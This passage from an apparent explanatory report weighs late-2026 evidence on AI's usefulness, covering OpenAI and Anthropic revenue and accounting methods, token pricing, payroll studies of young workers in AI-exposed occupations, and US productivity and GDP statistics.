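| End of July 2026 | $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion | 8.4 times |
| End of October 2026 | $50 billion | $81 billion | $131 billion | 2.4 times |

OpenAI's first figure comes from Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026) and its second from Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. OpenAI's October figure is based on the assumption that revenue stayed at about its September level, as it did through November. Anthropic's first two figures come from Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*, and its third from a securities filing covered in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

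The rate Todd saw in early 2026 lasted until July, and growth then slowed sharply. Anthropic's revenue has since grown at about 2.4 times a year, down from its earlier tenfold rate. Over the whole ten months, combined revenue still grew at about 5.8 times a year, faster than in 2025.

### How $70 billion became $50 billion

Annualized revenue is usually the past month's revenue multiplied by 12, but there is no standard method. Some companies start from a quarter or even a single day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). OpenAI declined to explain its calculation. According to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI adds subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year.

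Multiplying a month's revenue by 12 also multiplies anything unusual about that month. A one-off payment of $500 million would add $6 billion to the annualized figure. When a company is growing quickly, the annualized figure is also much larger than what the company has taken in. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion in October, but its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, based on the quarterly results in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

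In September 2026, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $70 billion. The following month, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The figures differ because they treat sales through partners such as cloud providers differently, not because OpenAI lost sales.

Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, and the provider keeps $20. Under gross accounting, the AI company records $100 of revenue and $20 of expenses. Under net accounting, it records $80 of revenue and the same profit. Anthropic uses the gross method, while OpenAI uses the net method for certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the companies.

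Both methods comply with US accounting rules. The choice depends on whether the AI company is the "principal" in the sale, which broadly means that it controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. The accounting professor Francine McKenna, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

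The gap between the companies depends heavily on whether revenue is counted gross or net. On a gross basis, Anthropic had about $81 billion in October and OpenAI about $70 billion in September, a gap of $11 billion. A source told Axios that net accounting would lower Anthropic's figure by 6% to 10%. On a net basis, Anthropic would therefore have $73 billion to $76 billion and OpenAI $50 billion, a gap of $23 billion to $26 billion.

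Growth rates are less sensitive to the method, as long as it stays the same. Lowering all of Anthropic's figures by 8% only reduces the ten-month rise in combined revenue from 4.3 times to 4.2 times. Mixing methods distorts growth much more. Comparing OpenAI's $40 billion in July with the $70 billion reported in September gives growth of 75%, while using the same method for both months gives about 25%.

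### Volume and price

Revenue growth understates the growth in AI use when the price per token falls. AI companies charge businesses mostly by the token, so if revenue triples while the price per token falls to a fifth of its earlier level, the number of tokens sold has risen 15-fold (3 divided by 1/5).

Prices do sometimes fall that quickly. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI cut the price of its Terra model by 80% in summer 2026, so OpenAI would have to sell five times as many Terra tokens to earn the same revenue from that model. Benzinga reports that prices across the leading US models fell by almost a quarter in about a month.

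But a 15-fold rise in tokens doesn't mean that AI does 15 times as much useful work. Revenue can be split further:

revenue = tasks × tokens per task × price per token

An analyst explains in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that agents take more steps than chatbots and use more tokens per task. If tokens per task rose fivefold in the example, the number of tasks only tripled, and each task cost the same despite the 80% fall in the token price. The tasks might be longer and more valuable, or the agents might just use more tokens than they need.

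A better model can make AI look more expensive and less used than it is. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5, but it nearly matched Opus 5.5's best FrontierCode score at about half the cost per task because it used far fewer tokens. If customers switched to Fable for the same tasks, the average price per token would rise and the number of tokens used would fall.

Anthropic has published one figure that helps separate price from volume. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. Adding back the $600 million raises third-quarter growth only to about 52%, so lower prices explain very little of the slowdown, and even less if they encouraged customers to use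 Claude more.

### Other influences on revenue

OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, while its computing capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, according to LexisNexis' *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025*. Both slightly more than tripled. Capacity may have limited sales, since a company can't sell more AI than its computers can run, or OpenAI may have bought capacity to match demand.

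Anthropic seems to have been short of computing capacity in 2026. In the third quarter it used $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term deals, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. It probably wouldn't have paid the higher price if it had spare capacity. During a shortage, a better model may lead to stricter usage limits rather than more revenue.

Revenue also depends on sales effort and new products. Reuters reports that OpenAI has teamed up with four of the world's largest consulting firms to win business customers. OpenAI's advertising business reached $1 billion in annualized revenue by August, according to Sacra. Advertisers pay to reach ChatGPT's users, so this income is poor evidence of how well the model works.

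Investors may also be subsidizing customers. A customer who pays $20 for a service that costs $30 to provide has shown that it is worth at least $20, but might cancel if the price rose to $30. Landymore puts OpenAI's operating loss for the last quarter at $13.5 billion. However, Sacra puts its gross margin at 33%, so its revenue more than covers the direct cost of providing its services, and the loss comes from other spending. The subsidy argument is weaker still for Anthropic, which had an operating margin of 15% in the third quarter before stock-based pay and charges for matching employee donations.

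Combined revenue can also fall when customers switch to other AI providers. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) reports that cost-conscious customers are turning to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. A firm that replaces a paid OpenAI or Anthropic model with a free one, or with Google's Gemini, which the series leaves out, lowers the combined figure even if AI does just as much work for it as before. A switch from OpenAI to Anthropic only moves revenue between the two companies, so the combined figure is better evidence about AI in general than either company's alone.

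### The value that free users get

Most of the benefit to people who use free chatbots never appears in revenue. Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay for it. If a student would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot and pays $20, revenue from the student is $20 and consumer surplus is $30. If a free chatbot then becomes just as good and the student switches, that revenue falls to zero and consumer surplus rises to $50.

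The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI had produced about $97 billion of consumer surplus in the United States in 2024. They asked people to choose between keeping their AI tools for a month and being paid to give them up. The average user wanted about $98 a month, and there were about 82 million adult users. OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2024 was $6 billion worldwide.

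The estimate is rough, because people aren't used to putting a price on something they get for free. But even if it were four times too high, the surplus would still be about four times OpenAI's revenue. Revenue can therefore leave out a large part of AI's usefulness, especially to consumers. Consumer surplus isn't a direct measure of capability, though, because it rises when more people start using the same model.

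### The flat months of autumn 2026

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target. Over the same period, models' scores on capability tests continued to improve. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by nearly half in two months.

The disappointing reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, seems to be part of the explanation. Forlini cites an early tester who preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding but was very impressed by how well GPT-6.2 could operate a computer. Customers choose between the models available at the time, so a company can improve its model and still lose business if a rival improves more. A company's revenue therefore depends largely on how its models compare with its competitors', while METR tests each model on a fixed set of tasks.

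Anthropic had a similar slowdown in the third quarter, while OpenAI's revenue rose by about 50%. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown to unpopular Opus models, concerns about data retention with Fable and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and mentions that demand may also be seasonal. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. The jump in Anthropic's revenue run rate to $81 billion by the end of October is evidence against this, but the company warns that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

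Two flat months at one company are therefore very weak evidence that AI has stopped improving. The two companies' combined revenue rose fourfold over ten months while prices were falling, which is much stronger evidence that AI has become more useful and would be hard to explain by accounting or market share alone. The rise doesn't show that capability rose fourfold, or that better models caused all of the growth, because businesses were also still learning how to use the models they had.

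Spending by existing customers is more informative than total revenue because those customers have already tried the product. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which normally means that its customers from a year earlier, including any who have since left, now spend nine times as much in total. Agents that use more tokens per task could account for some of that increase. But about 250 customers each spent more than $10 million in the past year, and companies with bills that large have good reason to check whether the work is worth the money.

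## Jobs for young workers in exposed occupations

Businesses that pay AI to do part of their work may need fewer employees, and people looking for their first job could be the first to notice. The best-known evidence comes from US payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower in June 2026 than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in less exposed occupations. They first released the study in August 2025 and have updated it since. They describe the results as early indicators, not as an estimate of what AI caused.

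### How researchers score exposure

Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already used for. The study's main scores come from a 2024 paper by Eloundou and three colleagues, in which GPT-4 rated each occupation's tasks in the O*NET database. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. It counts half if that would require extra software built around the model, and otherwise it counts zero. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, so an occupation with three tasks that count fully, four that count half and three that count zero scores 0.5.

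Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks score fairly high, and cleaners and manual laborers score low. But the ratings are one model's estimates of what was possible at the time, and they don't change as AI improves.

Exposure scores can also come from records of how people actually use chatbots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took each occupation's share of Claude conversations from the Anthropic Economic Index and divided it by the number of people who work in that occupation.

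Employment of young workers follows much the same pattern with either kind of score and with five others in the study. The result therefore doesn't depend on one model's ratings. However, all the scores tend to be high for office work, so anything else that hurt young office workers would produce the same pattern.

### The payroll comparison

ADP runs payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million US workers. The study uses a sample of firms that appear every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

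Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed occupation groups and grew about 10% in the other three. This is a 19% shortfall relative to the less exposed groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

More than half of the 19% shortfall comes from an actual decline in young workers' employment in exposed occupations, and the rest comes from growth in other occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these jobs disappeared. Some of that growth may come from people who would otherwise have taken jobs in exposed occupations. Suppose two groups of occupations each employ 100 young workers, and five people who would have joined the first group join the second instead. Employment is now 95 and 105, a shortfall of 9.5%, although only five people made a different choice and nobody is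 out of work.

Among older workers, aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed group, compared with 6% in the whole sample. The payroll data therefore contain no sign of widespread job losses.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations. The rate at which young workers left or lost jobs in those occupations fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed ones.

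The decline was also concentrated in occupations where Claude's users mostly hand over whole tasks. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10% less in occupations one standard deviation higher on this measure. Collaborative use of Claude had no clear relationship with employment in this age group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this pattern their most direct evidence that AI is involved, because most other explanations don't predict it.

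### Rival explanations

To check for other causes, the study compared employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, then adjusted for other differences between them. The table gives the gap in growth for 22- to 25-year-olds, with 95% intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
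| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

US interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and higher rates discourage hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, so adjusting for sensitivity makes no difference. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected knowledge work.

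Technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic. Quartz (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Marc Benioff of Salesforce admitted this, and that workers laid off by technology companies had been in their jobs for only about two years on average. A US tax change in 2022 also hurt these companies by ending the immediate deduction of software development costs. Under both explanations, the decline should be mainly in technology. But the gap hardly changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, and it was only slightly smaller when they left out technology firms.

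Exposed occupations outside technology also had a pandemic boom. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth, peaking around mid-2020. Relative employment had returned to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and has since fallen about 17 points further. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if firms were only reversing the boom, the decline should have stopped at the old level.

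That is a reasonable argument against a simple reversal. But exposed young workers were losing ground about as fast before ChatGPT came out as afterward. The fall was 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, or a little over 5 points a year, and has been 17 points since then, or a little under 5 a year. A 2026 study by Frank and colleagues also found that AI-exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT. Chatbots can't have caused the early part of the decline, and even GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of only about five minutes. Whatever caused the early decline may have continued.

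Remote work could be a cause, since new employees are harder to train from a distance. In 2026, Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings to show that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring mostly disappears after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis with the payroll data and found that the link became stronger. It isn't clear which data set gives the right result.

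Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference, halving the gap. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% college graduates, so comparing occupations by AI exposure partly compares graduate with non-graduate work. The market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labor research group, also says in BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished* that the number of young people with degrees is growing faster than the number of jobs that require one.

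But AI is especially good at reproducing the written knowledge that colleges teach. If it mainly replaces that knowledge, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. Education can't be the whole explanation, because relative employment also fell for young workers in exposed occupations with few graduates.

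### The comparison within firms

Young people in exposed occupations might work for firms that are doing badly. The study accounts for this by comparing occupations within the same firm. If an insurer cuts its young claims clerks and its young maintenance staff by 10% each, the method attributes both cuts to the insurer's troubles. If it cuts the clerks by 15% and the maintenance staff by 5%, the 10-point difference counts toward the effect of exposure.

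Earlier versions of the study led with results from this method, a relative decline of 13% in the first version and 16% in the November 2025 version. These results have proved fragile. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations. With the same rules for selecting firms as in August 2025, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen from about 11% to about 5% and is no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the next fifth held up, at about 12%. With looser rules, both declines are significant, at about 7% and 11%.

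The latest version leads instead with the 19% figure, which requires no statistical model but doesn't remove the effect of troubled firms. The within-firm results still point to a decline, though probably one smaller than the headline figure.

### What other data show

ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the average US firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, covers the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths was about 2 points in the survey (interval −5.5 to +1.1), compared with 13 points in ADP's payroll data.

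The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll data. They disagree mostly about education, health and public administration, where the survey found that young workers in exposed occupations did better than others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain some of the difference. The decline in office industries therefore looks real, but the evidence doesn't support applying the 19% figure to all young Americans.

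Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, whether they compared it with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed didn't change the result. This is compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who hoped to become a programmer but now manages a shop counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu used a monthly survey that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found too small to give clear results for narrow groups.

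The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the occupations of the whole US workforce, and its 2025 analysis by Gimbel and colleagues found no widespread disruption from AI. An effect as large as the one in the payroll data would be hard to detect in figures for the whole workforce. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. A 21-point gap in employment growth for those exposed young workers therefore amounts to at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample.

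Humlum and Vestergaard's 2025 study is stronger evidence against large effects. They surveyed Danish workers in exposed occupations about chatbot use in 2023 and 2024, linked the answers to administrative records, and found no significant effect on earnings or hours. Their data show who used AI, which exposure scores don't. But they ran the surveys before most workers had access to capable agents, and tracking people who already have jobs can't show the effect on people firms never hired. They also examined whole workplaces, but this only partly solves that problem.

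Using résumés and job postings, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found in 2025 that US firms that adopted generative AI cut back on hiring junior staff relative to other firms, which is consistent with the payroll data. Comparing firms by adoption tests AI's effect on hiring more directly than comparing occupations, but firms don't adopt AI at random. A firm that wants to cut costs might buy AI and freeze hiring at the same time, even if the AI does little. In 2026, Tucker at the Census Bureau found that government records by age and industry also point to fewer young people entering exposed work.

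Researchers also disagree about pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations using records of Claude use and found slower wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, but no detectable effect on employment. The employment result fits the payroll data for all ages combined, but the wage result differs from that of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found little difference in base pay. The wage effect was largest for low-paid service workers and absent for top earners. That is odd for a technology that people use so heavily for programming, so something other than AI may have slowed those wages.

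### The 1.5 million missing jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, an organization co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The report estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. It says firms never hired the missing workers, and gives AI as a possible cause alongside higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

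The number of missing jobs is an estimate of the difference between forecast and actual employment, so it depends on the years used for the forecast. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* extended the growth of 1.9% a year from 2015 to 2019 and found a shortfall of about 3 million. This figure seems to cover a somewhat larger group of jobs than the estimate based on a longer period, but the shortfall is also larger as a percentage, at about 8% compared with 4.5%. The longer period includes the 2008 financial crisis, which probably makes its trend less steep.

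Small differences in the assumed growth rate can greatly change the estimated number of missing jobs. Suppose a sector had 30 million jobs in 2019 and has 32 million seven years later. If the expected growth was 1.9% a year, the sector is missing 2.2 million jobs. At 1.2% a year it is missing 0.6 million, and at 0.9% it is missing none. All three rates could look reasonable, depending on which past years a researcher considers normal.

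White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Job growth has shifted away from white-collar work, but the starting date matters because firms were then still close to the peak of their pandemic hiring. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), the main white-collar industries began cutting jobs while increasing output well before AI threatened many of them.

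The report's figures on job postings are more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. But that average includes the hiring boom, so part of the drop could be a return to normal.

### Why employment says little about capability

Even if AI caused all of these changes, they would be a poor measure of what it can do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that making workers more productive can raise or lower employment, depending partly on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

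Suppose AI cuts the labor needed for each unit of output by 20%, and firms cut their prices by 20%. If the elasticity is constant, employment changes by this factor:

employment factor = 0.8 × 0.8^(−elasticity)

With an elasticity of 2, sales rise by 56% and employment rises by 25%, because 0.8 × 1.56 is 1.25. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equally capable AI, sales rise by only 12% and employment falls by about 11%. A better model that cut labor and prices by half would double employment in the first industry and reduce it by 29% in the second.

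Prices may fall by a smaller percentage than the labor needed per unit of output. If wages are half of a firm's costs, a 20% saving in labor allows a price cut of only 10%. Even with a price elasticity of demand of 2, employment would then fall by about 1%, whereas it would rise by 25% if prices fell by the full 20%.

It is just as hard to work backward from jobs to capability, because the same fall in employment can result from very different labor savings. If employment falls by 11% and prices fall in line with labor, AI might have saved 11% of labor with sales that don't respond to price at all, about 20% with a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, or 44% with an elasticity of 0.8.

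The shortfall for exposed young workers also hasn't grown faster as models have improved. It grew to 15% in the 32 months to July 2025, or between 5 and 6 points a year, and then by about 4 points in the next 11 months. Over roughly the same 11 months, the longest time horizon that METR had measured more than tripled. If AI is causing the decline, its pace seems to depend more on how quickly firms change their hiring than on how quickly models improve.

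Firms may also cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. Levanon says many employers see no reason to train a new graduate for work they think AI will soon automate. For example, a bank whose trainees take two years to become useful might stop hiring them because of the model it expects in 2028. Employment would fall now, even if today's models couldn't do any of the trainees' work, and the bank might start hiring again if the 2028 model was worse than expected.

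Surveys can show planned job cuts before employment data do. In a survey of finance chiefs, 44% expected AI-related job cuts, which would total about 0.4% of US jobs (Black Enterprise, 2026). To use such cuts as evidence of AI capability, researchers would need to know whether an AI system had taken over the work before the firm cut the jobs.

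## National productivity and output statistics

The national accounts, the official statistics on a country's output and income, should show whether firms produce more with the workers they have. Hiring data can't show this, though it can show that firms want fewer workers. If AI could do a large part of the economy's work and firms relied on it, output per hour would grow much faster than usual, and a growing share of income would go to the owners of computers and software. If AI were just as capable but firms hardly used it, the accounts would show little except spending on data centers.

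In late 2026, the US accounts show very heavy spending on AI equipment and productivity growth that is good but not unusual.

### Productivity growth in 2026

Labor productivity is output divided by hours worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes it every quarter for businesses outside farming. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8, puts growth in the third quarter at a yearly rate of 4.9%, the highest since 2020. Quarterly rates vary a lot, and over the full year productivity grew 2.4%. Since the end of 2019 it has grown 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% a year since 1947.

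Growth has picked up since the 2010s, but only to its long-run average. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues judge that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far, and that the pickup probably comes from causes that predate generative AI. They did most of that analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

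BLS also revises its figures, sometimes by more than any plausible effect of AI. In November, it put third-quarter growth at 3.6%, which it later raised to 4.9%. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025* also gave a lower yearly figure than the current one. In March, BLS lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 without changing output, which raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. It also put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2%, which could have been taken as the first sign of an AI boom. BLS must have lowered that figure since then, because 4.9% is now the highest rate since 2020.

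### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). BEA's first estimate was 3.4%. In that estimate, investment in information processing equipment grew at a rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%, according to Wiseman (2026) in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*.

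Much of the computing equipment used for AI comes from abroad, and GDP counts only domestic production. Suppose a US company pays $100 for a server and $90 of that goes to foreign manufacturers. Investment rises by $100, the Bureau of Economic Analysis subtracts $90 of imports, and GDP rises by $10.

Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to US GDP growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) cites an estimate that the imports took about 1.5 percentage points off the growth rate, and concludes that AI investment is holding the US economy back. But imports are subtracted only to remove foreign-made equipment already counted in the investment figure.

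The true net contribution was probably somewhat above zero. Econbrowser's calculation leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, which is mostly domestic work. Kommersant also reports that companies imported equipment early to avoid a tariff due in December. Equipment still in storage would count as inventory rather than equipment investment. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) identifies inventories as the main reason growth was faster than in the second quarter.

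In a Federal Reserve note that includes data centers and power facilities, Soto and colleagues find that AI-related investment contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 through early 2026, but that the net amount varied a lot between quarters, depending on imports. BEA has no separate line for AI, so the estimate uses broad categories that also contain ordinary office computers and power lines for factories. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports a higher-profile number from Torsten Slok, but it measures AI's share of GDP growth only if it excludes imported equipment.

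AI construction also displaces other construction, because some of the workers building data centers would otherwise have built something else. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, points out that investment in structures other than data centers has fallen since the start of 2025, and that some businesses can't find construction workers.

A data center adds the same amount to GDP during construction however capable its models turn out to be, so the construction is not direct evidence of what AI can do.

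If AI makes work more productive, output per hour should rise most in the industries that use it most. Soto and colleagues therefore compared three groups of industries. The high-exposure group contains information, finance, and professional and business services. The low-exposure group contains utilities, construction, transportation, and leisure and hospitality, and the rest are in between. Productivity seems to grow faster in the more exposed industries, but it did so before generative AI too, and the trends in all three groups have stayed fairly steady. A widening gap would be early evidence that AI is raising productivity, but as of July the gap had not clearly widened.

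### Why national output responds so little

A simple formula explains why even a very useful technology can be hard to see in national data:

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Here productivity means total factor productivity, the output growth that more labor and more capital don't explain. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of tasks automated by the average cost saving on those tasks. Exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues implied that AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks by value. Acemoglu assumed that automating 23% of those would be worth the cost within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. In trials with writers and customer-support workers, AI had saved about 27% of labor costs. Labor is only a little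 over half of total costs, so he put the overall saving at 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years.

The table shows what happens when either number is larger.

| Share of tasks | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 9.2% | 14.4% | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| 4.6% | 28.8% | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| 9.2% | 28.8% | 2.6% | 0.26% |
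| 30% | 40% | 12% | 1.1% |

Doubling both terms quadruples the gain to 0.26% a year, which is still smaller than the latest revision to yearly productivity growth. Only a case like the last row, with large savings on nearly a third of all tasks, would be obvious in the national figures.

Later progress in AI has made several of Acemoglu's assumptions out of date. His estimate that 23% of exposed tasks would be profitable to automate came from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a system built for its own images. A general language model can do many tasks without that expense, and the price of a given level of performance has fallen sharply. Adopting a model still has other costs, so the correct share is below 100%. Even if it were 100%, with the same savings per task, total factor productivity would rise by only about 2.9% over ten years.

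The 27% saving came from early chatbots that helped people write or answer customers. Agents can now complete some long software tasks alone, and 27% is probably far too low for that kind of work. It isn't clearly too low for the average task, since trials with programmers have found effects ranging from a slowdown to large gains.

Acemoglu also left out the possibility that AI would speed up research itself. This omission could matter more than the other two. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up AI development, though nobody has shown this for research in general. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare three older inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while it was spreading. The electric dynamo kept growth higher for longer because it led to new products and new ways of arranging factories.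 The microscope improved research, which can raise growth for longer still. They see signs that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, whereas Acemoglu models it like the light bulb, as a temporary boost to growth.

The formula has not been replaced, although it works best for modest savings. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) uses the same two factors and also accounts for bottlenecks.

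### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued in 2021 that a new technology as broad as AI can lower measured productivity before raising it. Firms have to redesign jobs and retrain people to use the technology well. This work is an investment, but the national accounts mostly don't count it as one.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees and sells $20 million of services a year. It moves five of them to redesigning its work around AI, and sales fall to $19 million. Measured productivity drops by 5%, even though the five employees are producing something valuable. Three years later they return to their normal work, and the new methods raise sales to $22 million. Measured productivity is now 16% above its low point, although the real improvement is 10%. On a chart, the dip followed by the rise looks like a J.

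The error in measured growth for the whole economy depends on how quickly this hidden investment rises as a share of output. If it goes from 1% to 2% of output in one year, measured growth that year is about one percentage point too low. If it then stays at 2%, it no longer lowers measured growth.

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, and *Research Spotlight*, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), notes that better data and methods later showed that computers were a major contributor. Part of the change was in the statistics themselves, since BEA didn't count software as investment until 1999.

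Baily and colleagues point out, however, that smartphones, cloud computing and earlier kinds of machine learning all matured during a period of modest productivity growth. Years of widespread use therefore don't guarantee that a technology will produce a productivity boom.

It is also hard to tell whether the US is in the dip of a J-curve now. Measured growth is higher than in the 2010s, though a dip could still be holding it down. The J-curve theory is a good reason not to read much into flat statistics, but it isn't evidence that a boom is coming, because the early years would look much the same if firms were wasting their effort.

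### What the statistics miss

The industries most exposed to AI are also among the hardest to measure. A steelmaker's output can be measured in tons, but statisticians often have to infer a law firm's output from its revenue. Suppose a firm spends 1,000 hours drafting 100 contracts and charges $1,000 for each. AI then halves both the hours and the price. If the official price index misses the price cut, the firm's output seems to have fallen by half. Since its hours also fell by half, its measured productivity doesn't change, even though its actual productivity has doubled.

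A similar problem arises when a product improves but its price stays the same. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, give the example of AI features added to programs such as Microsoft Office. If the subscription costs the same and the price index ignores the new features, measured real output doesn't rise.

AI is mostly an input that other businesses buy, so GDP counts it only through what those businesses sell. If a drug company uses AI to develop a medicine, the benefit appears in the drug industry's output. GDP still includes that benefit, but it is hard to trace back to AI. Coyle and Poquiz compare this to steam power, where statistics of the time would have recorded more engines and cotton cloth but not the invention of the factory.

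Free use is mostly missing from GDP. In spring 2025, about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's roughly 400 million weekly users paid for its standard plan. GDP doesn't include the consumer surplus of the others.

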